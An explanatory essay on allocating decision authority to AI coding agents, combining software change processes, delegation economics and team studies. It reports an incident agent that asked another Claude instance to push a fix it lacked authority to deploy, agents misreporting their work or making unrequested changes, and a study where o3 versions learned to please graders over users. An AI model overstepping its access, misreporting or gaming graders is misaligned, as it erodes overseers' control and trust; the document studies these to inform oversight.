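# How much decision authority AI coding agents should hold inside software organizations

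## What coding agents can decide and how a software change is approved

An AI coding agent plans and carries out software tasks set by a person, reading files, writing code and running commands. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot. Earlier coding assistants suggested a line or a function for a programmer to accept or ignore. In 2026, an agent can take a change most of the way from a bug report to the product customers use, a process that involves about a dozen decisions people used to make. Software organizations now have to settle which of these decisions an agent may make alone, which need a person's approval, and who is accountable for the result.

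Anthropic's position on whether an agent can approve a software change shifted within months. When the company launched its reviewing agent, Code Review, in March 2026, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* ruled out approval by the agent: "that's still a human call." By November, the company had an approving agent, Claude Approvals, in beta, according to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026).

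### The life of a change

A software team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that also holds the history of every edit. The team builds its product from one version of the code, called the main branch. Programmers normally prepare a change on a separate copy and then ask to have it added to the main branch.

The first decision in a software change is which task to do. A product manager or team lead has traditionally made it, often months ahead, because programmers' time was the scarce resource. Fung (2026), in *Running an AI-native engineering org*, recalls a six-month roadmap for Claude Code that was out of date by its third month; the team now plans shortly before it builds. Agents have also begun to choose tasks. The publisher O'Reilly describes an Anthropic employee who had not got round to fixing a known problem. A colleague's Claude picked up the open issue, fixed it and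 landed the change, and she found out only when her own Claude came across the fix. The agent had decided that the problem should be fixed then, and the employee who had meant to fix it had no say.

Design comes next. Senior engineers usually decide which parts of the system to change, where to store data, and which trade-offs to accept, sometimes with a written design document and a security review. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (Clinton) describes a tool, built by Anthropic's security staff, in which Claude reads a project's design document for likely vulnerabilities. Once the staff trusted Claude's risk ratings, they let teams approve their own projects whenever Claude rated the launch low-risk. A model's rating can therefore determine, before much of the code exists, whether a team needs a security specialist's sign-off.

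Programmers used to decide for themselves how to write the code, including the names and the choice of tests. Agents have taken over this step more than any other. According to Clinton, Claude writes about 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic, and Fung had not seen a commit (a saved set of edits) made without its help in about four months.

Programmers and agents also run commands to install packages, run tests, delete files or contact other machines. Programmers used to decide for themselves what to run on their own computers. Commands need separate treatment from code because a command takes effect at once, before any reviewer has seen it, while proposed code changes nothing until somebody runs or merges it. Similarly, when Copilot pushes code to GitHub, the project's automated workflows wait until a person clicks a button, since they may have access to tokens and secrets. GitHub's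 *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators waive the wait and get test results sooner.

When the author judges the work ready, they open a pull request (called a diff at Meta), which submits the change for review before it enters the main branch. Osmani describes a Claude Code command, `/ship`, that automates much of this stage. Claude commits the pending edits, opens the pull request in the user's name, reviews the change and fixes the findings it judges valid. It then watches the pull request for up to seven days, working on failed checks, conflicts with other changes, and review comments. The command will not commit files whose names look like secrets, or files that set the rules for agents and workflows. A person has to commit those by hand, which makes it harder for an agent to change its own instructions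 while doing other work.

Automated checks, also called continuous integration or CI, run on the proposal. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) lists that team's required checks, which cover code style, type errors, tests on several platforms, building and packaging. Any failure blocks the merge. Engineers chose beforehand which checks to require, and that choice binds every later change, so nobody makes a decision when the checks run.

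Code review is the examination of a change by a person or system other than its author. Traditionally, a colleague reads the change and asks whether it is correct and whether the next programmer will understand it. Greiler's *From Peer Review to Self-Review* points out that colleagues also learn the codebase this way. When a developer has an agent write the code, much of the first review moves into the exchange between the developer and the agent. The change can then reach the team already reviewed, in a sense, by the developer who requested it.

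Approval is the recorded consent that lets a pull request merge, which review comments alone cannot do. At Google, one reviewer's "looks good to me" is the default minimum, but Graphite's *How Google does code review* lists two further consents, one from an owner of the affected files and one for readability. GitHub keeps a second person involved when Copilot is the author by not counting the approval of the user who gave it the task toward the required number (*Review output from Copilot*). Since September 2026, however, Copilot's own approval can count. This option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). GitHub has also argued for keeping people involved in approval, concluding from interviews with developers that programming often involves trade-offs and that someone has to choose among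 them by the organization's own goals and standards.

Merging makes a change part of the shared codebase (Meta calls this landing). At Google, the change's author traditionally merges it once it has the required approvals. The platform blocks a merge until certain conditions, together called the merge gate, are met. GitHub's *Managing protected branches* gives passing checks and a set number of approving reviews as examples, and GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional rule that the owner of the affected code must approve. Because the gate runs automatically, whoever writes its rules may have the most influence over what merges. In Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, that person is the tech lead, who writes the reviewing agent's policy and sets the threshold for human attention, though a code owner must still approve.

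A merged change does not have to reach users immediately. Product owners and engineers traditionally decide when to release it. The Claude Code team puts new work behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off, and lets Anthropic employees use it before the public does. If something breaks, the author of the change and the engineer on call decide whether to fix the problem with another change or to revert, which undoes the merge. A revert restores the old code but does not recover records that the faulty code overwrote or money that it sent to the wrong account.

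### Authority, access and accountability

When people say that an agent "can" merge code, they may mean that its account has the technical access to do so or that the organization has given it the right to. Decision authority is that right. An agent has it over a matter if it may settle the matter without first getting someone else's consent. An engineer with administrator privileges, for example, may have the technical access to skip review on any change but no right to skip it on most changes.

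Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that investigates production incidents, which are failures in the live system. Its account could write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs. The agent had no authority to deploy a fix, and its account could not do so directly. After a model upgrade, the agent messaged another Claude instance on Slack on its own initiative and asked that instance, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concludes that organizations should limit an agent's access and actions, including its access to other agents, rather than rely on instructions to the model.

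Access permissions seem to be the right way to enforce limits on an agent, but they are coarse. An account that can merge a spelling correction can usually merge a new refund rule too, unless somebody has set up a finer restriction, such as one based on file paths in GitHub. An organization therefore has to decide what an agent is entitled to do before it can work out which permissions would enforce that.

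Accountability, the duty to explain a failure and put it right, is separate from authority. A manager who lets an agent approve routine changes has handed over authority but may still have to answer for a resulting outage. A platform's record of which account approved a change does not by itself establish who is accountable.

### Five degrees of authority

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A simple script may hold more authority than a very capable model. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. For a software organization, classifying individual decisions is more useful than classifying whole agents, because the same agent may be allowed to merge a documentation fix on its own but only to suggest a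 database change. The scale below sorts decisions by when a person can stop the agent. In this scale, "review" means review by a person, though other software may read the change at any degree.

1. Propose only. The agent recommends or drafts, and a person carries the matter out. Code Review worked this way at its launch, when it could comment on a pull request and could not approve one.
2. Act after consent. The agent carries out the step once a person has agreed to it. Clinton writes that an internal version of Claude Tag, another Anthropic agent, merges more than half of the company's code while engineers own final approval, although the same article also speaks of code that Claude both reviews and merges.
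3. Act after a delay in which a person can object. The agent announces what it will do, waits, and goes ahead if nobody stops it.
4. Act with review afterwards. The change takes effect, and a person examines it later.
5. Act with no review of the individual change. People watch totals such as the rate of reverts, and nobody looks at this change unless something goes wrong.

Waiting for objections is older than coding agents. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, uses a version of it for people. Chromium's *Code Reviews* requires anyone who wants to remove a code owner without that owner's approval to wait five working days for feedback from the other owners. The change may then land if it has three approvals and no objections. This rule is stricter than the third degree, which requires no approvals, but both set a fixed period in which one objection is enough to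 stop the change.

Moving from the second degree, consent, to the third, delay, means that a request people are too busy to read goes through instead of waiting. In moving from the third degree to the fourth, the question is whether the organization can undo what the agent has done, because a reviewer who finds a fault afterwards can only repair it.

Real arrangements don't always fit a single degree. Anthropic's staff review a risk-weighted sample of automated approvals, so changes in the sample are at the fourth degree and the rest are at the fifth. If a person approves every change without reading it, the agent is formally at the second degree but close to the fifth in practice.

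An agent can gather most of the evidence needed to delete unused code, such as a function that no other part of the program calls. It can search for callers, build the program without the function and run the tests. If the deletion turns out to be a mistake, a revert restores the function in full. It is therefore reasonable to review such changes after they are made, or not to review them individually. The main risk is deleting code that looks unused but is named in a configuration file or run by a yearly job. Where such code is common, the third degree suits better. The team may not know in advance who remembers the yearly job, so it cannot name the right approver, but it can give that person a few days to object.

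A change to payment logic, such as a new rule for rounding refunds, may be a single line, far easier to write than the deletion was to verify. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to test, the correct rule may be in a contract the agent has never read, and reverting the change does not recover refunds already paid. Here the agent should propose the change, or make it only after someone who knows the rule consents. Companies drew this line for human authors too. Pivot's engineering handbook, *Code Review and Approval*, applies code ownership rules to the company's payments and billing service because it is mission-critical and highly domain-specific, and exempts ordinary features. The Claude Code team likewise requires a person to approve every change to certain file paths, however its risk classifier rates the change.

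A file's location is only a rough guide to the risk of changing it. Fixing a typo in a code comment is safe even in the payments folder, while a harmless-looking edit to a shared date function can change what every customer owes.

### Why volume makes the question pressing

Organizations face most of these choices because the number of changes now makes it impractical for a person to read every one. Anthropic (2026) reports an average of around 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. If each change took five minutes to read, reading them all would occupy about 26 people full-time at May's rate and more than 300 at September's.

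The September figure needs some care because it looks more like the top of the curve, while the May figure is an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart of daily merges, which shows about 1,000 on weekdays in January, about 3,000 by late May and about 17,000 in early September, with a peak of 30,401 on September 9. The unit also changed, from pull requests in January to almost only change requests from Antique, Anthropic's new in-house review tool, by mid-July. Even at 17,000 a day, though, the rise since May is nearly sixfold.

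The number of merges measures activity, which may have little to do with value. A team that splits one piece of work into ten changes multiplies its count by ten without giving customers anything more, and a bad change and its revert can count as two. Estimates of what Anthropic gained are much lower than its growth in code, and Fung, who runs one of the teams concerned, tells other engineering leaders, "don't confuse throughput with success." The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while the median answer in an internal poll of 130 research staff put the gain in output at about four times. Kwa (2026), writing at the evaluation group METR, starts from the same eightfold rise and estimates that a researcher's total effective output more than doubled.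 The poll relies on staff members' guesses about their own output. Kwa's estimate assumes that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025 and that code is no more verbose, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the modeling.

The volume of changes still matters for approval, because a worthless change can break the product as badly as a valuable one, and a person or a tool has to check both. Speeding up the process can also increase the volume. Anthropic found that every time it removed a bottleneck, it immediately produced even more code. If the same is true of approval, an organization that lets agents approve more changes will also have more changes to approve.

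## The economics of delegating a decision

When code changes arrive by the thousand, the right to approve them may give little control over them. In their work on companies, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a board they hardly control, and the board in turn may follow its top executives.

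### Formal and real authority

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (the boss) hires an agent (a human subordinate) to look for a project worth doing. There are at least three possible projects, and they all look alike at first. Each would bring the principal some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, such as new skills or an easier job. Some are so bad that a person who knows nothing about the projects would rather do nothing than pick one at random.

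| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | The principal's profit from her favorite project |
| b | The subordinate's private benefit from his favorite project |
| α | The fraction of B that the principal gets, on average, from the subordinate's favorite |
| β | The fraction of b that the subordinate gets, on average, from the principal's favorite |
| E | The probability that the principal learns what the projects are worth |
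| e | The probability that the subordinate learns it |

α and β are each greater than 0 and at most 1, and a value of 1 means that the two parties want the same thing. Raising E or e takes effort, and each further increase takes more effort than the last. The payoffs that follow are gross, meaning that they don't subtract the principal's own effort.

Suppose the principal keeps formal authority. With probability E she knows the payoffs, picks her favorite and earns B. Otherwise she depends on the subordinate. If he knows the payoffs, he proposes his own favorite, and she accepts because αB is better than nothing. Her expected payoff is

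EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Now suppose the subordinate has formal authority. If he knows the payoffs, he carries out his favorite and she earns αB, even if she knows of something better. If he doesn't know and she does, he takes her suggestion and she earns B. Her expected payoff is

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves E × e × (1 − α)B. If both parties' efforts are held fixed, formal authority therefore has value only when both know the payoffs and they want different things. A principal who has not investigated the decision has no grounds for overruling the agent.

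The value of keeping authority disappears as the principal's workload grows. In an invented example where B is $100, α is 0.8, E is 0.5 and e is 0.6, she expects $74 if she keeps authority and $68 if she gives it away. If her workload grows until E is only 0.05, she expects $50.60 and $50, so her right to decide is worth 60 cents. At E = 0 both expressions reduce to eαB, and although she still signs, the result is the same as if she had handed over the decision. A reviewer who approves code without reading it is in this position, because the coding agent has decided what merges even though the reviewer's consent is on record. An AI system can also gain real authority earlier in the process. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that this can happen when the system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even if managers keep the final sign-off.

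Blind approval is rational in this model only because α is positive. Aghion and Tirole note that a very negative α, which means the subordinate could impose very bad decisions, is a reason not to delegate formal authority. If a type of code change does harm on average, a reviewer with no time to read such a change should reject it.

Aghion and Tirole's main reason for a principal to give away formal authority is that it motivates the subordinate, who has less reason to investigate if he expects his boss to overrule him. When the boss holds authority, the subordinate's marginal benefit from raising e is (1 − E)b. When he holds it, the benefit is (1 − βE)b, which is larger whenever β is below 1. In the first example, with E still at 0.5, delegation breaks even if it raises e from 0.6 to 0.8. Aghion and Tirole also find that a firm should give its bosses somewhat too many subordinates, because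 an overloaded boss can't interfere much, while a boss with spare time couldn't credibly promise not to interfere.

This reason for delegating does not seem to apply to coding agents. There is no obvious reason an agent would read fewer files just because a person might reject the result. An AI's effort can't be taken for granted, though. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) mentions agents that hide their abilities to avoid a user's goal. If e stays the same whoever decides, keeping formal authority never lowers the principal's gross payoff. The case for giving it up then has to rest on the reviewer's time and the cost of delay. Aghion and Tirole also model delay, in a version where the principal investigates only after receiving a proposal and loses profit while she does so. The sooner the product will be obsolete, the less thoroughly she investigates.

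They also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which the subordinate starts without approval and the principal can stop the project later at a cost, so she steps in only when the loss is large enough to justify that cost. This arrangement suits code changes that can be fully reverted. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, adapts the distinction to AI agents but assumes that the firm's owner, who keeps formal authority, cannot reverse what an agent has already done with the firm's resources. A refund sent to the wrong account is closer to this case.

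### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

How much a principal knows depends on effort and on how easily other people can tell her things. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, call knowledge specific if it is hard to pass on, like the quirks of a particular machine, and general if it is easy to pass on, like a price. To bring a decision together with the relevant knowledge, a firm can either move the knowledge to whoever holds the right to decide or move that right to whoever has the knowledge.

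Jensen and Meckling draw the trade-off as two curves. As a decision moves down the hierarchy from the chief executive, the cost of poor information falls, because people lower down often know more about the matter, but the cost of inconsistent objectives rises, because those people have aims of their own. The best level is the one where moving the decision one more step down would reduce the first cost by exactly as much as it raised the second. Even at that level, the firm makes some bad decisions because of poor information and some because of conflicting aims.

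The knowledge needed for a code change is usually in more than one place. The coding agent has just read the relevant files and run the tests, while somebody in finance knows what the refund contract requires. Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it. By that standard, a reviewer who has only opened a pull request has not received the agent's knowledge, just as someone who has only bought a physics book has not learned physics. Moving knowledge from people to the agent is difficult because somebody has to know beforehand which facts will matter, or else pass on a much larger body of facts, most of them useless. This difficulty is often overlooked in hindsight, when a crucial fact, such as the existence of a yearly job that calls an apparently unused function, looks easy to have passed on.

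Coding agents probably change these costs unevenly. An agent can read a thousand pages of documentation for very little money, so written knowledge becomes nearly general for it, while unwritten knowledge stays specific. Whether this favors delegation depends on who receives the knowledge. Jensen and Meckling give the examples of Mrs. Fields' Cookies, which used new information technology to direct its shops from headquarters, sometimes hour by hour, and J.C. Penney, which used satellite television to let store managers choose their own stock. Similarly, better summaries from a coding agent would make it easier for a tech lead to decide, while putting the refund contract in the repository would make it easier to let the agent decide.

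### Why leave a decision with a person

The motivation argument may not apply to coding agents, but it still applies to the people who work with them. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) reworks Aghion and Tirole's model with the AI on the principal's side. With probability E, the AI learns the payoffs at no further cost and then picks the option the principal likes best. The subordinate is a person with his own preferences who must make an effort to learn anything. The principal chooses whether the AI or the subordinate has the final say.

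Her payoffs are the two expressions above, with the AI in the boss's place. The person puts in less effort when the AI decides, for the same reason as under an interfering boss. Effort also falls as the AI improves, whether the AI or the person decides. Athey and her colleagues describe the danger that people "fall asleep at the wheel."

In their simplest worked version, effort e costs the person e²/2 and b equals 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is $100, α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and E is 0.5. If the AI has authority, the person chooses an effort of 0.5 and the principal expects $72.50. If the person has authority, effort rises to 0.9 and the principal expects $86. The principal does better by leaving the decision with the person, even though the AI never picks the wrong project when it knows the payoffs. Athey told Miller (2020) that being in charge "motivates them to pay attention."

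With these numbers, a principal who lets the AI decide would do better with no AI at all unless E exceeds about 0.89. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI than it could build, to keep its people working. But the example makes a favorable assumption about the person, who would always find the answer if there were no AI to rely on. Once E reaches α, the AI should decide no matter how hard the person would have worked.

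Applying this to code review raises another difficulty. The person in the model works hard because he wants his favorite project to be chosen. A reviewer may not care much which version of an agent's change merges, in which case b is small and the right to approve the change adds little effort. The argument looks stronger for an engineer who owns a piece of the system and has to get up at night when it breaks.

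### When a review pays for itself

Aghion and Tirole's expressions give a simple rule for deciding what to review. Once a coding agent has opened a pull request, a proposal exists, so e is 1. The principal's payoff from keeping the decision is then αB + E(1 − α)B. The first term is what she gets by approving the pull request unread, and the second is what reading it adds. The pull request is worth reading if the second term exceeds the cost of reading it.

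A software team cannot easily estimate α, but it can try to estimate losses. Let q be the chance that a change is harmful and L the loss if it is. The average shortfall, (1 − α)B, is then qL. Let d be the chance that a review catches a harmful change, which does the work of E, and let c be the cost of the review, including the delay. Without review, the expected loss is qL. With review, the team pays c and still expects to lose q(1 − d)L on the harmful changes that get through. Review therefore pays when

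q × d × L > c.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that q is 0.2 percent and d is 30 percent. A potential loss of $50,000 then justifies spending $30 on review, and a potential loss of $2 million justifies $1,200. If an engineer's hour costs $120, those amounts cover fifteen minutes and ten hours of review, respectively.

At $30 per change, review only about breaks even against a $50,000 loss, because most reviews find nothing. Among 10,000 changes, 20 are harmful and reviewers catch 6, so they read about 1,667 changes, at a total cost of about $50,000, for each harmful one they stop.

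Companies estimate q with risk scores, and studies of code review give some idea of d. However, d should count only the faults that a reviewer catches and that tests and other existing checks would miss. Similarly, L is the loss that remains after a revert.

The cost c includes more than wages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats skimming a change as a reviewer's cost-benefit decision, and observes that review capacity does not grow just because agents can produce more patches. When the number of reviewers is fixed, time spent on one change is unavailable for others, so c rises with the volume of changes even if salaries don't. Such a team should probably rank changes by the expected loss prevented per minute of review, then work down the list until time runs out.

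The rule's result also depends on who bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task personally, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker's gain from checking has the same form as the rule: the AI's error rate, times the chance of detection, times what the worker personally has at stake, minus the cost of checking. With the invented figures above, a reviewer who bears 1 percent of a $2 million loss has reason to put $12 worth of effort into checking, while the company would want up to $1,200 worth.

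Huang and colleagues prove that an AI can make such a worker less valuable to an institution even though the worker behaves rationally. A small difference in ability can also determine whether a worker does the whole task personally or delegates it without checking the result. Their example from real data involves only one clinician, who took about a third less time per case with an AI's output available and got 15 of 38 cases fully right instead of 17. That drop in accuracy could easily be chance.

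The same gap can exist between a company and everyone else. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that human capacity to check AI output is becoming the scarce resource in the economy, and that a firm can rationally deploy unchecked work when it keeps the gains and others bear part of the risk. A company that counts only its own losses in L will review too little of the code that other companies depend on.

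### What takes the place of diverging interests

Both theories from the 1990s assume subordinates with interests of their own. A coding agent has no career or salary, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) accepts that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. Still, α falls below 1 whenever the agent tends to produce something other than what the principal wanted, whatever the reason.

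When developers object to what a coding agent did, the reason is often that it misread or disregarded an instruction. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for such objections. Among the 16,118 episodes they kept, the agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38 percent, misread the developer's intent in 27 percent and misreported its own work in 23 percent, with some overlap. In one case, a developer who wanted separate pages asked for pagination, and the agent took that to mean infinite scrolling. In 44 percent of the misreadings, the developer's request had left an important gap, making it what an economist would call an incomplete contract.

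These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents go wrong. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with data from 42,920 agent runs at Meta. Its classifiers flagged 16 percent of runs for not following instructions and 7 percent for changes nobody had requested. The total for all misbehavior was 29 percent, but that includes endless loops and failed tool calls, which mostly waste time. Better models fail to follow instructions less often, with a rate of 13.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 compared with 18.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models date from 2025, so current rates may well be lower.

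Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the principal can verify without effort, from soft information, which she can treat only as a suggestion. A log from the automated checks is hard information, while an agent's statement that it has tested everything is soft. Developers often catch agents misreporting their work in this way, so a reviewer who relies on such a statement has hardly raised E.

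Training can also give an agent habits that work like interests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models learn to please their grader, meaning whatever scores their answers in training or testing. They made two copies of each of several versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run. One copy learned from invented documents that graders preferred one coding style while users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred another, and the other copy learned the reverse. Later versions increasingly followed the graders' supposed preference, whereas a model that simply served its users should have followed theirs. In a separate example, a late version was asked for a random odd number, saw a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones, and answered 4.

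The o3 versions in the main experiment had no safety training, so the effects may not be the same size in products in use. If the habit persists in those products, it threatens the review rule because a reviewer is a kind of grader. An agent that has learned to satisfy graders may produce changes that look right to reviewers, and d would then be lowest for the faults that the habit causes.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the classic theories of delegation were not developed with AI systems in mind, and recommends adjusting an AI's authority continuously as evidence about it accumulates. That seems better than settling α once, particularly when a new model can change it overnight. But a good record is weaker evidence if the agent behaves well mainly when it expects to be checked.

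### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses an average loss, which is a poor guide to rare disasters. If each change had, besides its ordinary risks, a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 billion loss, the expected loss per change would rise by $1,000. If reviewers would catch such a fault 30 percent of the time, the added risk would justify another $300 of review per change, ten times the $30 from the earlier example. Yet a team that merges 1,000 changes a day would see such a loss only about once in three years, so it would learn very little about whether the risk is real from two years without one. A company that could not survive the loss should also be willing to pay more than the average loss to avoid it.

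The rule also leaves out what reviewers learn. People become good at judging code partly by writing and reading a lot of it, including the dull parts. When machines do the routine work, fewer people gain the experience needed to check the difficult work, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop." A review that isn't worth $30 today may therefore still raise d for years. A company could train people more cheaply than by having them review thousands of nearly harmless changes, but it would have to do so deliberately.

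Finally, the rule covers only one change at a time. One change might store each customer's currency for an hour to save database calls, while another, merged the same day, lets customers switch currency at checkout. Each is correct on its own, but together they charge some people in the wrong currency, and someone who reads only the first change, however carefully, has almost no chance of catching the fault. A hundred changes can form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500. Pinter models a related but less immediate problem across the whole economy, where every firm's misdirected AI work raises the chance of a common loss and no firm takes its own contribution into account. Pinter's central estimates suggest that this common risk adds little misdirected work for now, though the estimates come from asking AI models for plausible values.

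## What studies of self-managing software teams found

The economic models concern one boss and one subordinate, but software companies have mostly delegated decisions to teams. In agile development, a family of methods that spread through the industry after 2001, the people who do the work are expected to plan it and divide it up themselves. Studies of these teams are the closest available record of how delegation has worked in software, although most of them covered teams made up only of people.

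### What a team may decide

The psychologist J. Richard Hackman sorted teams by how many of four functions management leaves to them. Each level adds one function to the previous one.

| Level | What the team newly controls | Example in software |
|---|---|---|
| Manager-led | Doing the work | Programmers build what a manager assigns |
| Self-managing | How the work proceeds | The team divides up tasks and changes the plan when something slips |
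| Self-designing | Its own membership, structure and rules | The team picks its members and writes its own review policy |
| Self-governing | Its overall direction | The maintainers of an open-source project decide what the software is for |

On this scale, the Claude Code command `/ship` is roughly self-managing for the length of one pull request, but it isn't self-designing, because a person is responsible for the files that set the rules for agents.

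Hackman's levels describe the team as a unit and don't specify how much freedom each member has. A team that settles every design question together may have a lot of autonomy even though each programmer has little. Moe, Dingsøyr and Dybå (2010), in *A teamwork model for understanding an agile team*, cite earlier research suggesting that self-managing groups can control their members more rigidly than traditional managers do. A company can therefore let a team approve its own changes without letting an agent on that team decide anything alone.

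### Trust and monitoring

Autonomy brings self-managing teams risks as well as benefits (Haas, 2010). Claus Langfred identified one risk in a 2004 study of 71 self-managing teams of MBA students. After four months, the students filled out questionnaires about how they felt about each other. Members of teams with high trust monitored one another's work less. Teams that combined little monitoring with a lot of individual autonomy tended to perform poorly, presumably because people who work separately don't come across each other's mistakes by accident. Langfred concluded that "all teams need at least some level of monitoring" (WashU, *Too much of a good thing*).

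A developer who trusts a coding agent and leaves it to work alone for hours has created much the same combination of trust and autonomy. But one cause of the problem is weaker with agents. People may hesitate to check a friend's work because checking looks like an accusation, and nobody needs to be tactful with an agent. Reviewing still takes time, but a team can automate some of the monitoring.

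Moe and colleagues found a similar lack of monitoring in a software company, a very different setting from student teams. They followed six developers in Norway for nine months, with 60 observations and 17 interviews. The project, a planning system for owners of cables and pipes, was the company's first with Scrum, an agile method in which a team plans and delivers its work in short phases called sprints. A Scrum master is supposed to support the team without commanding it.

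Although the team was nominally self-managing, each developer kept to one part of the system, as people at the company always had. The Scrum master thought the budget didn't allow for several people to do the same thing. One developer spent a lot of time adding support for Oracle and other database technologies, work the Scrum master thought the team had agreed to postpone. Another explained a new database at a daily meeting and then went on vacation. The others couldn't work out how to use it and spent more than 100 hours rewriting it.

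When a subcontractor's map component arrived late and unstable, only two developers knew enough to work on it, and a colleague who had finished his own part could not help. The team also forgot some parts of the system, partly because nobody was responsible for the whole. The client approved the final installation eleven months late. By then the two remaining developers had spent 1,400 hours finishing a project that the company had budgeted at 4,000 hours.

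The subcontractor would probably have delayed any team, and we can't tell from a single case how common these problems are. But the mechanism is plausible. Moe and colleagues found too little trust rather than too much, and developers stopped reporting problems because they thought the Scrum master overreacted. Developers also had so much individual autonomy that they didn't learn what the others were doing, which made it hard for the team to manage anything together.

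Coding agents can reproduce both of the smaller incidents. The unwanted Oracle support resembles the unrequested changes in Meta's agent runs. The database rewrite may be the more useful warning. Unless an agent writes down its reasons for a design, they can disappear when its session ends, leaving the team like colleagues whose database expert is away and will not return.

### Faster responses, and fewer of them

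There is better evidence that autonomy makes teams quicker. In *Toward Agile*, Lee and Xia (2010) surveyed North American project managers about how their teams had dealt with changing requirements. Of the 505 usable responses, 399 had complete data on cost and schedule. The average project had 34 people and a $2 million budget, and lasted a year. Lee and Xia measured autonomy by asking how freely the team chose its tools, set its goals, handled requested changes and assigned its staff. These decisions span more than one of Hackman's levels.

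The study separated two things that people often lump together as agility. A team has high response efficiency when it needs little time, money and staff to make a given change. Response extensiveness is the share of requested changes that the team makes. The study used managers' answers to estimate standardized coefficients. Each coefficient is the predicted difference in an outcome, in standard deviations, when the cause is one standard deviation higher.

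| Relationship | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Autonomy → efficiency | 0.247 |
| Autonomy → extensiveness | −0.272 |
| Extensiveness → efficiency | −0.397 |
| Efficiency → functionality | 0.298 |
| Extensiveness → functionality | 0.396 |

Functionality here means the manager's judgment of how well the finished system met its goals and its users' needs. Autonomous teams were more efficient, partly because they made fewer of the requested changes. This indirect effect was about 0.11 (−0.272 × −0.397) and the direct effect was 0.25, so making fewer changes accounted for roughly 30 percent of the total gain in efficiency.

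By the same arithmetic, autonomy appears to have had no net effect on functionality, because greater efficiency raises it by about 0.11 and leaving out changes lowers it by about 0.11. This calculation and Lee and Xia's model both assume that autonomy affects functionality only through these two routes, and the whole model explains less than 14 percent of the variation in functionality. More efficient teams did finish closer to schedule and budget.

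Follow-up interviews on ten of the projects make the numbers easier to believe. The manager of a $30 million project at a dairy company recalled, "We said 'No' to a lot of change requests." The manager also admitted that the team was efficient but not always effective. People would make a change that seemed fine, then discover that they had forgotten to set up the security correctly.

A coding agent with more authority probably wouldn't become selective in the same way, because companies build these agents to carry out requests and an agent has no schedule to protect. If an organization lets its agents act without approval, it may get the faster responses without the refusals, and someone else will then have to decide which features not to build.

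### Approval by people outside the team

Many companies send significant changes for approval to a senior manager or a change advisory board, which is a committee outside the team. Alternatively, a teammate can approve them during code review, which can also satisfy separation of duties. Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle (2019) compared the effects of these approaches in DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*. DORA, a research program now at Google, had gathered data from over 31,000 professionals in six years.

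DORA's measures of delivery include deployment frequency, lead time (how long a change takes to reach users), time to restore service after a failure, and change fail rate (the share of changes that cause a failure). Respondents whose organizations required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Forsgren and her colleagues found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower change fail rate. Their data supported the hypothesis that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. Respondents who knew how to get a change through the approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

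In a passage from *Accelerate* (2018) posted on Goodreads' *Accelerate Quotes*, Forsgren, Humble and Gene Kim associate outside approval of changes with slower delivery and recovery, find no correlation with the fail rate, and call it worse than having no approval process at all. According to the reading notes *Book thoughts and notes accelerate*, requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no correlation with delivery performance. That result is not evidence for or against a company sending only an agent's riskiest changes to a person.

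The result on speed is partly built into the measure, so it counts for less against outside approval. A committee that meets every two weeks lengthens lead time whatever else it does, and lead time helps define a low performer. The fail rate is a better test of whether boards do their job, but the 2019 report describes earlier research on it inconsistently. It first says the research found a negative correlation between heavy approval and fail rates, which would favor the boards, then in the next paragraph cites the same research as finding no benefit. The second description fits *Accelerate*, so the first is probably a mistake.

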